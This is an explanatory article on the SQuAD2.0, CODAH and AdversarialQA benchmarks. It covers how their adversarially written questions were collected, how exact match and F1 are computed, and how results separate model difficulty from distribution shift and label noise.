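# SQuAD2.0, CODAH and AdversarialQA as robustness tests for language models

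## Question answering tests, scores and distribution shift

SQuAD2.0, CODAH and AdversarialQA are datasets of English questions and answers, with questions intended to make language models answer wrongly. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD2.0, which adds more than 50,000 questions to an existing reading test that the accompanying passage does not answer. *CODAH* (Chen, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2019) introduced 2,801 questions about common sense, mostly written by students who could see how a model answered each one. *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) introduced AdversarialQA, a set of 36,000 questions, each accepted only if a particular model had failed it.

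Researchers use these datasets to measure robustness, which is how well a model's performance holds up when its inputs change in ways that should not matter or come from a new source. A low score is hard to interpret because the questions may be difficult even for a model trained on similar ones, or they may simply differ from those in the model's training data.

### Two task formats

SQuAD2.0 and AdversarialQA both build on SQuAD1.1, a version of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset made from Wikipedia articles (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016, *SQuAD*). The task is extractive question answering, in which a system receives a passage and a question and must answer by selecting a span, an unbroken run of words, from the passage. For example, one passage describes precipitation as condensed water vapour that "falls under gravity", and the correct answer to "What causes precipitation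 to fall?" is the span "gravity". The system gets no list of options, so every span is a candidate, and a passage of 120 words contains 7,260 of them. Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, wrote the 107,785 questions on 536 articles. They were instructed to use their own words, and the interface disabled copying from the paragraph. By design, every question had an answer in its passage, but SQuAD2.0 later removed this guarantee.

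CODAH takes its format from SWAG (Situations With Adversarial Generations), a dataset of 113,000 questions derived from video captions (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018). In this format, a system receives one sentence and the beginning of the next, and chooses the most sensible of four endings. In one SWAG item, a woman on stage takes a seat at the piano. The right ending is that she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys"; in a wrong one, she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll. No passage contains the answer, so choosing well requires knowing what people do at pianos. The score is accuracy, the share of right choices, and random guessing earns 25%.

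### Exact match and F1

Extractive answers need a more forgiving measure than right or wrong, because two people who agree on an answer may still mark slightly different spans. Rajpurkar and colleagues therefore defined two scores in 2016. Exact match (EM) is the share of answers identical to a reference answer, meaning one that a person gave. F1 measures word overlap, and it combines two quantities:

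- precision (P), the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the model's answer
- recall (R), the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the reference answer

F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose the reference is "New York" and the model returns "New York City". Two of the model's three words are in the reference, so precision is 2/3. Both reference words are in the model's answer, so recall is 1. F1 is then (2 × 2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8, while exact match is 0. Both measures ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". If a question has several reference answers, the highest F1 counts. The dataset's score is the average over all questions, which papers usually print as a percentage. On SQuAD2.0's unanswerable questions, abstention (returning "no answer") scores 1 and any other response scores 0.

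People do not reach 100 on these measures. When Rajpurkar and colleagues treated one crowdworker's answer as the prediction and the others as references, people scored 77.0 EM and 86.8 F1 on the test set of the first release. Most mismatches were differences in where the answer started or ended, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough", which earns an F1 of 0.67. F1 can also give too much credit, because it counts shared words and ignores meaning. If the reference answer is "New York", then "near New York" and "New York City" both earn 0.8.

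### Models and fine-tuning

Three models recur in the early studies. *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2016) introduced one of them, BiDAF, a small network with about 2.6 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It computes which words of the question are relevant to which words of the passage, and predicts where the answer starts and ends. It uses ready-made word vectors and learns the rest of the task from the question data.

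In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first trained a network of up to 340 million parameters on books and Wikipedia, chiefly by hiding some of the words and adjusting the network until it predicted them well. This stage, called pretraining, needs no questions or answers. They then fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on examples of one task, such as SQuAD's passages, questions and answers. Fine-tuning is fast by comparison, taking about half an hour for SQuAD on one of Google's Cloud TPU processors. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) kept BERT's basic design but trained it for longer, in bigger batches and on more than 160 gigabytes of text, compared with BERT's 16. On SQuAD1.1's validation questions, Bartolo and colleagues measured F1 scores of 77.5 for BiDAF, 90.3 for BERT and 93.6 for RoBERTa.

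A fine-tuned model's score on a test depends on both the test and the dataset used for fine-tuning. For example, BERT fine-tuned on SQuAD1.1 has seen tens of thousands of questions in one style, each with an answer in the passage, so it was never trained to abstain.

### Difficulty and distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data used to test it. Test data are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. Moving from SWAG to CODAH is a shift even though the format stays the same, because SWAG's situations come from video captions, while people made up CODAH's and often built them around idioms, negation or simple arithmetic. A shift can also occur without anyone trying to fool the model. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) compares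 natural with adversarial shift, and tests whether changes in the kinds of answers, in sentence structure or in the reasoning required predict the drop in performance.

Brittleness is a large loss of performance after a small or irrelevant change to the input. For example, a model is brittle if adding one sentence unrelated to the question changes its answer. Brittleness is one kind of robustness failure, and another is a gradual decline in performance as the questions become less like the model's training data.

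A low score on a new dataset can then mean two things:

- **Difficulty:** the model has trained on questions of this kind and still fails.
- **Shift:** the model has trained on other data and fails here.

Zellers and colleagues gave the first of these a formal definition. Take a dataset D of N questions, remove question i, train the model on all the others, and call the result fᵢ. Then compute its loss L, a measure of error, on the question left out, and average over all questions:

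I(D, f) = (1/N) × Σ L(fᵢ, question i)

By their definition, a dataset is adversarial to a type of model f if this average is high. Training and test questions come from the same source, so distribution shift cannot cause a high average. Nobody trains a large model N times, so researchers hold out a fixed share of the questions, such as a fifth, and train on the rest.

*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) proposes an experiment to distinguish gaps in the training data from weaknesses in the model when a model fails a "challenge dataset", a test set that exposes a weakness in existing models. The experimenter fine-tunes the failing model on a small sample of the challenge data, then tests it again on both the original and the new questions. If the model recovers on the new questions, the original training data probably lacked variety. If it still fails, it has a weakness that some exposure to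 the challenge data does not fix. If its score on the original test falls, training that suits one dataset hurts performance on the other, for instance because correct answers are distributed differently in each.

Real results tend to fall between the first two outcomes. On CODAH, BERT scored 41.3% after training on SWAG alone and 69.5% after further training on CODAH itself, while people scored 95.3%. The further training closed about 28 points of the initial 54-point gap between BERT and people, so those points count as distribution shift. The other 26 count as difficulty, though more training data might reduce them, since each training run had only about 2,240 CODAH questions. Difficulty measured this way always depends on the model and how much training it has had.

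Human scores help test a third explanation for low model scores, which is that the questions are faulty. If a reference answer is wrong, or a question has two good answers, more training won't help, and a low score is weak evidence about the model's ability. High human accuracy makes this explanation less likely.

### Why human-level scores prompted new tests

By the end of 2018 models had matched the human figures on both parent datasets. SQuAD's 2016 baseline, a simple statistical model, scored 51.0 F1. Within months *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a dataset of questions about news articles, put the best published system on SQuAD at 77.8 and argued for harder alternatives. BERT, in its strongest configuration, reached 93.2 in October 2018, against 91.2 for people on the SQuAD1.1 leaderboard. On SWAG, the best existing models scored less than 60% when the dataset was introduced in August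 2018. In October Devlin and colleagues reported 86.3% for BERT, between the 85.0% of a single expert and the 88.0% of five annotators together. These human figures are rough (SWAG's rest on 100 questions, and SQuAD's on one person's answer at a time), but a few points either way would not have changed the conclusion researchers drew. Analyses had already found models succeeding on SQuAD through shortcuts, rules that work on the training data without the ability the test is meant to measure, such as picking any date when the question asks "when". If a model could reach the human score that way, the field needed questions on which shortcuts fail. Between about 2017 and 2020 several groups tried to produce them by building tests against models or their known tendencies.

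### Three meanings of "adversarial"

The authors of all three datasets call their questions adversarial, and each group means something different by it.

Crowdworkers wrote the unanswerable questions in SQuAD2.0 without testing them against a model. They looked at a paragraph and its existing SQuAD1.1 questions, then wrote a new question on the same topic that the paragraph could not answer. They also highlighted a plausible but incorrect answer in the paragraph, a span of the right type that could mislead a careless reader.

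CODAH's question writers worked with a model in the loop. Each wrote a prompt and four endings, then saw which ending a BERT model fine-tuned on SWAG had picked. Students earned extra course credit if the model was wrong, and the same amount again if it was still wrong after fine-tuning on other people's submissions. This gave them a reason to look for weaknesses that training would not fix. But Chen and colleagues kept every valid question, including those that BERT had answered correctly when they were submitted.

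AdversarialQA keeps only questions that a model fails to answer correctly. A crowdworker writes a question about a passage and highlights the answer, the model returns its own answer, and the software computes the F1 between the two. If the F1 is above 40%, the model's answer counts as correct and the crowdworker has to try again. The threshold is deliberately loose so that answering "New York City" instead of "New York", which scores 80%, counts as correct. Bartolo and colleagues ran the procedure separately against BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. The model used in each run scores 0% exact match on the resulting questions because of how they were selected, so that score is not evidence of how other models, or even a newly trained copy of the same one, would perform.

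Adversarial filtering removes existing questions or answer options that a model handles correctly. To build SWAG, the standard example, Zellers and colleagues used a language model to generate 1,023 wrong endings for each caption. They then trained simple classifiers to tell real endings from generated ones by style alone, replaced the generated endings that the classifiers easily rejected with ones that were harder to detect, and repeated the cycle until the classifiers' accuracy fell from around 60% to near chance. This was meant to remove annotation artifacts, which are accidental patterns in how a dataset was written that give answers away, such as right answers tending to be shorter. A filter only protects against the kinds of model it uses, and SWAG's were weak, which may partly explain why BERT did well on it so soon. Despite the similar name, adversarial filtering is different from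 adversarial writing with a model in the loop. Bartolo and colleagues distinguish the two because a filter runs as a separate stage, usually after the data exist, whereas a writer who sees the model's answer can learn from it and write a harder question next.

Automatic edits change existing test items without a question writer. In 2017, Jia and Liang used a program to add distractor sentences to SQuAD passages. These sentences resemble the question but leave its answer unchanged. Another of their programs made questions unanswerable by swapping names, numbers and adjectives according to fixed rules. Such edits are easy to produce and repeat, but a model can learn their pattern. Rajpurkar and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that the distractor sentences no longer easily misled models trained on similar examples, whereas SQuAD2.0's questions stayed hard for models trained on SQuAD2.0.

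## SQuAD2.0: questions that the passage does not answer

Rajpurkar and colleagues attributed the shortcuts that models had learned partly to SQuAD1.1's guarantee that the passage answered every question. A model could return the span that looked most related to the question without checking that the passage supported it. Adding unanswerable questions would solve this only if no surface feature set them apart from the rest. Otherwise, models would learn that feature as a new shortcut.

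### Relevance and plausible answers

Rajpurkar and colleagues set two requirements for the new questions. Each question had to appear relevant to the paragraph's topic. Otherwise a model could abstain whenever the question and the paragraph shared few words. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible answer of the type that the question asks for. Otherwise a model could, for example, reject "What company was founded in 1992?" just because the paragraph mentions no company.

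One paragraph from the article on the US Endangered Species Act mentions the Migratory Bird Conservation Act of 1929, a 1937 treaty against hunting right and gray whales, and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A crowdworker asked, "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" Both "1937" and "treaty" occur in the paragraph, so counting shared words suggests that the question has an answer. Looking for an answer of the right type also turns up a candidate, because the paragraph contains the names of laws. The crowdworker marked "Bald Eagle Protection Act" as the plausible answer. To abstain, a model must detect that this is the name of a 1940 law and that the paragraph never names the treaty.

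Earlier methods of producing unanswerable questions had failed to meet one requirement or the other. In a relation extraction dataset from 2017, 65% of the automatically generated negative examples had no plausible answer. Other researchers had paired SQuAD questions with different paragraphs from the same article, but these paragraphs often had little to do with the question. NewsQA's question writers saw only a summary of each news article, so 9.5% of their questions had no answer in the full text. The final dataset excluded those questions. Jia and Liang's program kept questions on topic but produced only a few kinds of question.

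### How crowdworkers wrote the questions

Rajpurkar and colleagues gave each crowdworker a whole SQuAD1.1 article and asked for up to five questions per paragraph that the paragraph alone could not answer. Each question had to mention people, places or things from the paragraph. Workers used the existing SQuAD1.1 questions as examples, so that the new ones would look answerable.

The instructions showed crowdworkers how to turn an answerable question into an unanswerable one. In their example, a paragraph on decentralization gives a definition by the United Nations Development Programme, and an existing question asks for it. Replacing the programme's name with "the local government", which the paragraph also mentions, makes the question unanswerable, and the old answer becomes the plausible but wrong one. This technique produces subtle questions because an unanswerable question can differ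 from an answerable one by a single phrase. It can also produce odd questions if the crowdworker edits carelessly.

Rajpurkar and colleagues paid workers $10.50 an hour and suggested spending seven minutes on each paragraph. They discarded the work of anyone who wrote 25 or fewer questions on an article, because people who misunderstood the task tended to quit early. This left 53,775 unanswerable questions, which they combined with SQuAD1.1's answerable ones. The training set has 86,821 answerable and 43,498 unanswerable questions, a ratio of about 2:1, and only 285 of its 442 articles have any unanswerable questions. For the development and test sets, they dropped the articles without unanswerable questions, which brought the ratio to about 1:1. The test set has 4,530 answerable and 4,332 unanswerable questions.

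### Types of unanswerable question

To see what made the questions unanswerable, Rajpurkar and colleagues read a random sample of 100 from the development set. The examples below paraphrase the passages and quote the questions.

| Type | Share | The passage | The question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 9% | Several hospital pharmacies outsource risky preparations. | "What types of pharmacy functions have never been outsourced?" |
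| Antonym | 20% | The extinction of the dinosaurs let rainforests spread. | "The extinction of what led to the decline of rainforests?" |
| Entity swap | 21% | A third assessment report projected a rise of 9–88 cm. | "What was the projection of sea level increases in the fourth assessment report?" |
| Mutual exclusion | 15% | BSkyB waived a charge for subscribers with two or more premium channels. | "What service did BSkyB give away for free unconditionally?" |
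| Impossible condition | 4% | Union forces left Jacksonville, fought at Olustee, then returned and held the city until the war ended. | "After what battle did Union forces leave Jacksonville for good?" |
| Other | 24% | Researchers concluded in 2011 that a variant of *Y. pestis* caused the Black Death. | "Who discovered Y. pestis?" |
| In fact answerable | 7% | | |

In mutual exclusion, the question contains a word that is incompatible with the passage. For example, BSkyB's offer came with a condition, so it cannot answer a question that says "unconditionally". Jia and Liang's program can produce only antonyms and swapped entities or numbers. These make up 41 of the 100 questions, so the other 59 needed a human writer.

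Davis (2021), in *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts*, argues that all these types except the faulty one are questions with an invalid premise. That description fits the BSkyB question, because no unconditionally free service existed, but it fits "Who discovered Y. pestis?" less well, because somebody did discover the bacterium and the passage just doesn't mention who. A system with wide general knowledge could answer that question correctly and still score 0, because SQuAD2.0 tests whether the passage supports an answer. Davis also describes a type of question that the crowdworkers probably rarely wrote, which readers can answer by combining the passage with background knowledge. For example, many American readers of the Jacksonville passage could name the war that the Battle of Olustee belonged to, even if the passage left it out. It is unclear whether such a question counts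 as answerable.

### Abstention and the mix of questions

Each system in the 2018 experiments estimated the probability that the question had no answer, as well as the probabilities of the candidate spans. It abstained if the no-answer probability was above a threshold and otherwise returned its best span. For example, a model that puts the no-answer probability at 0.4 abstains if the threshold is 0.3 but answers if it is 0.5.

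Rajpurkar and colleagues set each model's threshold to the value that gave the highest F1 on the development set, then used it on the test set. This worked slightly better than taking the model's most probable output. They suggested that this might be because a third of the training questions are unanswerable, compared with half of the test questions. A model that has learned the training proportions may therefore abstain too rarely.

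The mix also affects what a score means. If a share *a* of the questions is answerable, and a system scores A on those and U on the unanswerable ones, its overall score is

a × A + (1 − a) × U

Take a system that is right on 90% of answerable questions and 80% of unanswerable ones, a second system with those two figures reversed, and a third that always abstains. Their scores depend on the ratio of answerable to unanswerable questions:

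| System | 50:50 | 90:10 | 10:90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on 90% of answerable, 80% of unanswerable | 85 | 89 | 81 |
| Right on 80% of answerable, 90% of unanswerable | 85 | 81 | 89 |
| Always abstains | 50 | 10 | 90 |

The first two systems look equally good on SQuAD2.0, where about half the questions have answers, but one would do much better if most questions had answers and the other if most didn't. If only 10% had answers, a system that always abstained would beat both. A single SQuAD2.0 score is therefore a poor guide to how a system would do with a different mix, and it doesn't show whether the system guesses too much or abstains too much.

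### The first results

Rajpurkar and colleagues tested three systems, all 2017 designs with an added no-answer option. BiDAF-No-Answer is a version of BiDAF. The other two are versions of DocQA, a related design, one with ELMo and one without. ELMo uses a pretrained language model to represent each word according to the sentence around it. The table gives F1 scores.

| System | SQuAD1.1, test | SQuAD2.0, test | SQuAD2.0, development | Other paragraphs as negatives | Rule-based negatives |
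|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF-No-Answer | 77.3 | 62.1 | 62.6 | 76.6 | 84.8 |
| DocQA | 81.0 | 62.3 | 64.8 | 79.2 | 84.8 |
| DocQA + ELMo | 85.8 | 66.3 | 67.6 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| People | 91.2 | 89.5 | 89.0 | | |

The best system scored 66.3 on the SQuAD2.0 test set, closer to the 48.9 it would have scored by always abstaining than to the human score of 89.5. Rajpurkar and colleagues had trained it on SQuAD2.0's own training set, which included more than 43,000 unanswerable questions, so the 23-point gap between the system and humans is evidence of difficulty rather than distribution shift. The one known difference between the training and test questions was the proportion that were unanswerable, and tuning the threshold for abstaining allowed for that.

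The gap on SQuAD1.1 was only 5.4 points, but the two gaps are not quite comparable. The human score on SQuAD1.1 is based on single answers. For SQuAD2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and used the majority answer, which removes some careless mistakes. Doing the same for SQuAD1.1 would probably have raised its human score and widened the gap.

The last two columns of the table come from a more controlled comparison. Rajpurkar and colleagues kept the articles and answerable questions of the SQuAD2.0 development set, but replaced the crowdworkers' unanswerable questions with automatically generated ones in about the same proportion. One version paired existing questions with other paragraphs from the same article, and the other used Jia and Liang's program to edit the questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues retrained all three systems for each version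 on unanswerable questions of the same kind. DocQA with ELMo then scored 83.0 and 89.6, against 67.6 with the human-written questions. Because every system was tested on the kind of question it had trained on, the differences of 15 and 22 points reflect how hard the unanswerable questions were to recognise.

The plausible answers also worked as intended. When DocQA with ELMo wrongly answered an unanswerable question in the development set, its answer was identical to the crowdworker's plausible answer 54.9% of the time. For the other two systems, the figures were 48.6% and 55.0%. People's scores suggest that they made fewer such mistakes, but their wrong answers matched the plausible answer nearly as often, at 46.4%.

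### When models passed the human score

Stanford keeps the test set private and runs submitted models on it, so its official leaderboard is a fairly clean record of progress. The entries for the three baseline systems date from 30 May 2018. Over the next few months, several teams tried to improve abstention by adding a component that checks a proposed answer. Davis describes one example, U-Net, which combines a part that points to an answer, a part that points to "no answer" and a verifier. It reached about 75 F1 in September 2018, when the best entry on the leaderboard scored 77.1.

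Pretraining then raised scores considerably. A single BERT model scored 83.1 F1 in November 2018. On 20 March 2019, a system from the Harbin Institute of Technology and iFLYTEK that combined several BERT-based models became the first to pass the human score on both measures. It scored 87.1 EM and 89.5 F1, compared with 86.8 and 89.5 for humans, and its lead in F1 was only 0.02 points. Models passed the human scores less than ten months after the baselines, whereas they had needed about two years to pass the human F1 on SQuAD1.1.

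Single models followed in July 2019. RoBERTa beat the human F1 but fell 0.011 points short on exact match, about one question in a test set of 8,862. An anonymous entry called UPM passed both human scores six days later. IE-Net, an ensemble that Ricoh researchers submitted in June 2021, has the highest score, 93.2 F1. The newest entries date from September 2023, and Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded no change to the leaderboard's code between October 2023 and March 2025.

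These systems mostly trained on the same questions as the 2018 baselines, although some teams added synthetic ones. Their success suggests that the original 23-point gap was due more to the models than to a shortage of examples. SQuAD2.0 was difficult for BiDAF and DocQA even with training, but by the middle of 2019 it was no longer difficult for the best fine-tuned models.

### Are the questions easy to detect?

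In *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC*, Yatskar (2018) sorted SQuAD2.0's unanswerable questions by type but did not measure how easily a model or a person could detect them. Two later papers nonetheless cite Yatskar for the finding that the questions are easy. Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva (2024), in *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering*, call them "generally easy to detect", and *Explainable Semantic Text Relations* (2025) describes them as "relatively easy".

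His comparison covered 230 unanswerable SQuAD2.0 questions, from 50 randomly chosen passages in the development set, and he divided them into five types plus a remainder that turned out to be answerable:

- **Entity salad (21.3%):** a nonsensical combination of names or terms, such as "What infinite hierarchy implies that the graph isomorphism problem s NQ-complete?" No passage could answer it.
- **False premise (21.3%):** the question contradicts the passage, as when it asks when a correlation is positive and the passage states that it is strictly negative.
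- **Missing information (16.1%):** the passage could well have contained the answer but doesn't, such as a record temperature for January in an article about temperature extremes.
- **Content negation (16.1%):** the question asks for the opposite of something in the passage, such as who did not cause the dissolution of the Holy Roman Empire.
- **Topic error (13.5%):** the question concerns something that the passage mentions but is not about, such as earthquakes in all of California when the article covers Southern California.

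Yatskar contrasted this with QuAC, a dataset of dialogues in which the person asking cannot see the passage. In QuAC, 71.2% of the unanswerable questions he examined were cases of missing information. He concluded that SQuAD2.0 focuses on confused questioners and that some of its questions are unlikely to come from anyone who has not already studied the passage. His criticism concerns how realistic the questions are, but unnatural questions can still be hard for a model. A system that relies on word overlap may treat an entity salad as relevant even when a human reader finds it nonsensical.

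His own experiments don't suggest that the questions were easy for models of the time. He trained BiDAF++, an improved BiDAF with ELMo, on SQuAD2.0, and it scored 70.5 F1 on the development set, where always abstaining would score about 50 and people scored 89.0. The same design trained on QuAC scored only 25.4. Training on SQuAD2.0 instead of QuAC therefore raised the score by about 45 points, a difference due to distribution shift, but the model still scored 18.5 points below people.

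Models that see the question without the passage provide better evidence on detection. Such a model would do well if unanswerable questions had a recognisable style. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) reports that a question-only model predicted answerability in SQuAD2.0 with 63% accuracy, when guessing would give about 50%. Question-only models exceeded 70% on Natural Questions and TyDi QA, whose questions came from people who wanted to know the answer. The comparison is rough because the share of unanswerable questions may differ between datasets, but it supports Rajpurkar and colleagues' view that showing crowdworkers the existing questions made the new ones look similar.

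The 13 points above guessing still show that some annotation artifacts remain in the dataset. One of them involves negation. *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (2020) reports that 85% of the SQuAD2.0 questions that contain "n't", and 89% of those that contain "never", are unanswerable. A model can exploit this by abstaining whenever a question contains a negation. This shortcut also complicates tests that negate a question to see whether the model detects the change. Its effect on the overall score is limited, however, because negation accounts for 9% of the unanswerable questions in Rajpurkar and colleagues' sample and 16.1% in Yatskar's.

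On balance, these questions have been easy for strong fine-tuned models to detect since 2019, but there is little evidence that they were easy to detect when the dataset appeared. Abdumalikov and colleagues' results are another reason not to dismiss the questions. Training on SQuAD2.0's unanswerable questions taught their model to abstain on other misleading passages, even though, as they note, the creators of Natural Questions expected detection to be trivial.

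### Faulty questions

Some of the questions labelled unanswerable have answers. Rajpurkar and colleagues found 7% in a sample of 100 and Yatskar found 10.9% in a sample of 230, and with samples this small the two figures are compatible. Questions labelled unanswerable make up 48.9% of the test set, so at these rates between 3.4% and 5.3% of all test questions would have the wrong label. A reader who answered all of these correctly would lose up to that many points. People scored 10.5 points below a perfect score, so wrong labels could account for a third to a half of their apparent errors.

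A system that passes the human score on the leaderboard has agreed with the dataset's labels more often than a majority of crowdworkers did. A fine-tuned model may do that partly by learning the habits of the people who wrote the questions. The best system's F1 is 93.2, and wrong labels could account for much of the remaining 6.8 points, so differences of a point or so near the top are weak evidence that one model reads better than another.

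Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter standard in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They gave 250 SQuAD2.0 questions to several large language models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed 86 questions as badly written and kept the other 164, correcting the labels of 4. The rejected share, 34%, is much higher than earlier estimates of noise because it includes questions too open-ended to have a definite list of right answers, such as "What did the Edict do for Huguenots in France?" It also includes careless edits, such as "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", which a crowdworker apparently produced by changing "is" to "isn't" in a SQuAD1.1 question.

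The models averaged 56.2 errors on the original 250 questions and 9.9 on the cleaned set, so Vendrow and colleagues attributed 82% of the errors to the benchmark. That percentage may not apply to the leaderboard systems, because they could learn what kind of answer the dataset expects from 130,000 training examples, while the models Vendrow and colleagues tested had only a prompt.

Some of the remaining errors were real mistakes by the models. One passage in the cleaned set explains that contractors have utility lines marked before they dig a foundation, which reduces the risk of damaging them. The question is "What does digging a foundation prevent damage to?" Digging is what could damage the lines, so the right response is to abstain. Of the 24 models in the study, 20 answered with the utility lines.

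## CODAH: commonsense questions written against a model

Unlike SQuAD2.0's crowdworkers, CODAH's writers saw how a model answered their questions. CODAH's questions come with no passage to search, so a model has to rely on what it learned in training.

### Why SWAG needed a successor

BERT had passed the human expert's score on SWAG, but Chen and colleagues doubted that it had a person's common sense and argued that it was exploiting regularities in the dataset. This was plausible because every right ending came from a human-written caption, while every wrong one came from an older type of language model. A model could therefore do well by recognising machine-written text, without using common sense, and SWAG's filtering was too weak to rule this out.

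One way to check was to give BERT questions in the same format from another source. Chen and colleagues kept SWAG's four-ending format, so a model fine-tuned on SWAG could answer CODAH questions without modification. But they had people write all four endings, so a model could no longer find the answer by recognizing machine-written text.

### How students wrote the questions

Most of the writers were computer science students at Northwestern University who already knew how neural question answering systems work. They wrote their questions against the smaller version of BERT, which answered 80.7% of SWAG's validation questions correctly after fine-tuning. A web page showed the model's choice immediately, so students could test an idea and then vary it.

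If students had received credit only for fooling this model, they would have had an incentive to write many similar questions. A student who noticed that BERT miscounts animals could submit twenty questions about counting animals. Another who found that BERT tends to choose long endings could make every correct ending short. These questions would all fool a model trained on SWAG, but a model trained on a few of them would quickly learn the pattern.

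The second reward, for questions that still fooled the model after fine-tuning, gave question writers less reason to use such tricks. Chen and colleagues used cross-validation to award it. They divided the questions into five parts, fine-tuned the model on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this with each part as the test. If a trick or a habit of style recurred in the training parts, the model could learn it, and questions that relied on it would earn less extra credit. The reward was meant to prevent annotation artifacts and repetitive questions, but Chen and colleagues did not search the finished dataset for artifacts or remove questions that contained them.

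To collect tens of thousands of questions, the CODAH paper suggests updating the model as submissions arrive, so that writers always face the strongest version. A writer could then submit questions that teach the model a false pattern and earn credit by exploiting it later. To reduce this incentive, the paper suggests giving more credit for success in cross-validation than for fooling the current model.

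The students and a few anonymous contributors submitted 4,149 questions. Four of the researchers read them all, with the endings shuffled and BERT's answers hidden so they could not favour questions BERT had answered wrongly. They removed duplicates, questions with language errors or wrong answers, and questions with several sensible endings or none. This left 2,801 questions, including those BERT had answered correctly. The 116 named contributors wrote a median of 20 questions and a maximum of 86.

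### Types of question

Chen and colleagues also labelled the questions that depend on one of five kinds of reasoning. Three of their examples are:

- **Negation:** A man's rebuttal was "clearly not nonsensical". The right ending is that it had some reasons behind it, and one of the wrong endings is that it made no sense.
- **Polysemy (words with several meanings):** An architect takes out his compass. The right ending has him drawing the dimensions of a building, while two wrong ones have him finding north and exploring the open sea.
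- **Quantitative reasoning:** A woman walks two dogs to her car while carrying a cat. The right ending has her put all three animals in the back seat, and the wrong ones give other numbers.

The other two categories are idioms, such as breaking the ice on a first date, and reference, where the model must track who is doing what. Three quarters of the questions fit none of the five categories. Chen and colleagues had tried to devise categories that covered every question, but could not apply them consistently.

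Chen, D'Arcy and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT and GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, on SWAG and then on the new questions. They reported both models' scores by category in *AQuA*, the first version of their paper.

| Category | Questions | People | BERT | GPT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idioms | 249 | 97.5% | 69.5% | 72.6% |
| Reference | 133 | 100% | 63.1% | 71.0% |
| Polysemy | 108 | 91.7% | 62.9% | 55.2% |
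| Negation | 116 | 100% | 60.0% | 60.5% |
| Quantitative | 87 | 97.6% | 51.5% | 49.5% |
| Other | 2,108 | 94.9% | 64.9% | 65.7% |
| All | 2,801 | 95.3% | 64.5% | 65.3% |

In the revised paper, BERT's score rose to 69.5% overall and 58.2% on quantitative questions. It trailed people by 39 points on quantitative questions and by 26 points on the whole dataset. With only 87 quantitative questions, chance alone could move that score by about 10 points in either direction, so this result would be weak evidence by itself. But Lin, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Common Sense Beyond English*, later found the same weakness in a stronger model, RoBERTa, on a different selection of CODAH questions. RoBERTa scored 61.3% on quantitative questions and 81.6% overall. Their percentages imply that only 31 of the 1,000 test questions were quantitative, but the category is more likely to be harder if two models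 both do worse on it. BERT's scores on negation, polysemy and reference are too close to rank those categories.

### Shift and remaining difficulty

The revised paper gives these scores for the larger version of BERT:

| Training, or other basis for the score | Accuracy on CODAH |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| BERT, fine-tuned on SWAG only | 41.3% |
| BERT, fine-tuned on CODAH only | 67.5% |
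| BERT, fine-tuned on SWAG, then CODAH | 69.5% |
| People | 95.3% |

Training on about 2,240 CODAH questions took BERT to 67.5% on CODAH, while training on SWAG's much larger set took it only to 41.3%. Using both added just 2 points to the CODAH-only score, so SWAG taught BERT little that was useful for CODAH beyond what it could learn from a small sample of CODAH itself.

In the first version of the paper, GPT-1 scored 38.1% after training on SWAG alone, slightly below BERT's 42.1%, although the students wrote their questions against BERT and never saw GPT-1's answers. The questions apparently exploit weaknesses that the two models share.

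Scores also changed considerably between versions of the paper, because of unstable training rather than anything to do with common sense. In the first version, BERT's results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points after training on CODAH alone, compared with 0.7 for GPT-1. Some of BERT's runs had probably failed to learn the task, which can happen when a large model trains on few examples. With CODAH training alone, BERT averaged 49.6% in that version, 18 points below the revised figure, which made the dataset look much harder than it was. The abstract in the workshop proceedings still names GPT-1 as the best baseline, at 65.3%.

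### Comparing CODAH and SWAG with equal training data

CODAH's training sets are much smaller than SWAG's, which could explain why models do worse on CODAH. To check this, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned both models on a sample of 2,241 SWAG questions, the size of a CODAH training set, and tested them on SWAG's validation questions.

| Training and test data | BERT | GPT-1 |
|---|---|---|
| SWAG, full training set | 83.7% | 80.2% |
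| SWAG, 2,241 training questions | 75.2% | 63.6% |
| CODAH, about 2,240 training questions | 67.5% | 62.3% |

With equal amounts of training data, the gap between SWAG and CODAH shrinks from 16 points to 8 for BERT, and from 18 points to 1 for GPT-1. Chen and colleagues concluded that CODAH is somewhat more difficult than SWAG, but by much less than the full-size comparison suggests. They recommended combining several independently collected datasets in the same format, because training on SWAG and testing on CODAH is harder than training and testing on SWAG.

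The raw scores may understate the difference, because people find CODAH much easier. On SWAG, BERT with the reduced training set scored 10 points below the human expert's 85.0%. On CODAH, it scored 28 points below the human score. GPT-1 was 21 points below on SWAG and 33 on CODAH. The gaps differ partly because cleaning removed CODAH questions without one clear answer, and SWAG's human score is only approximate. Still, a larger share of the models' errors on CODAH were on questions that people answer easily.

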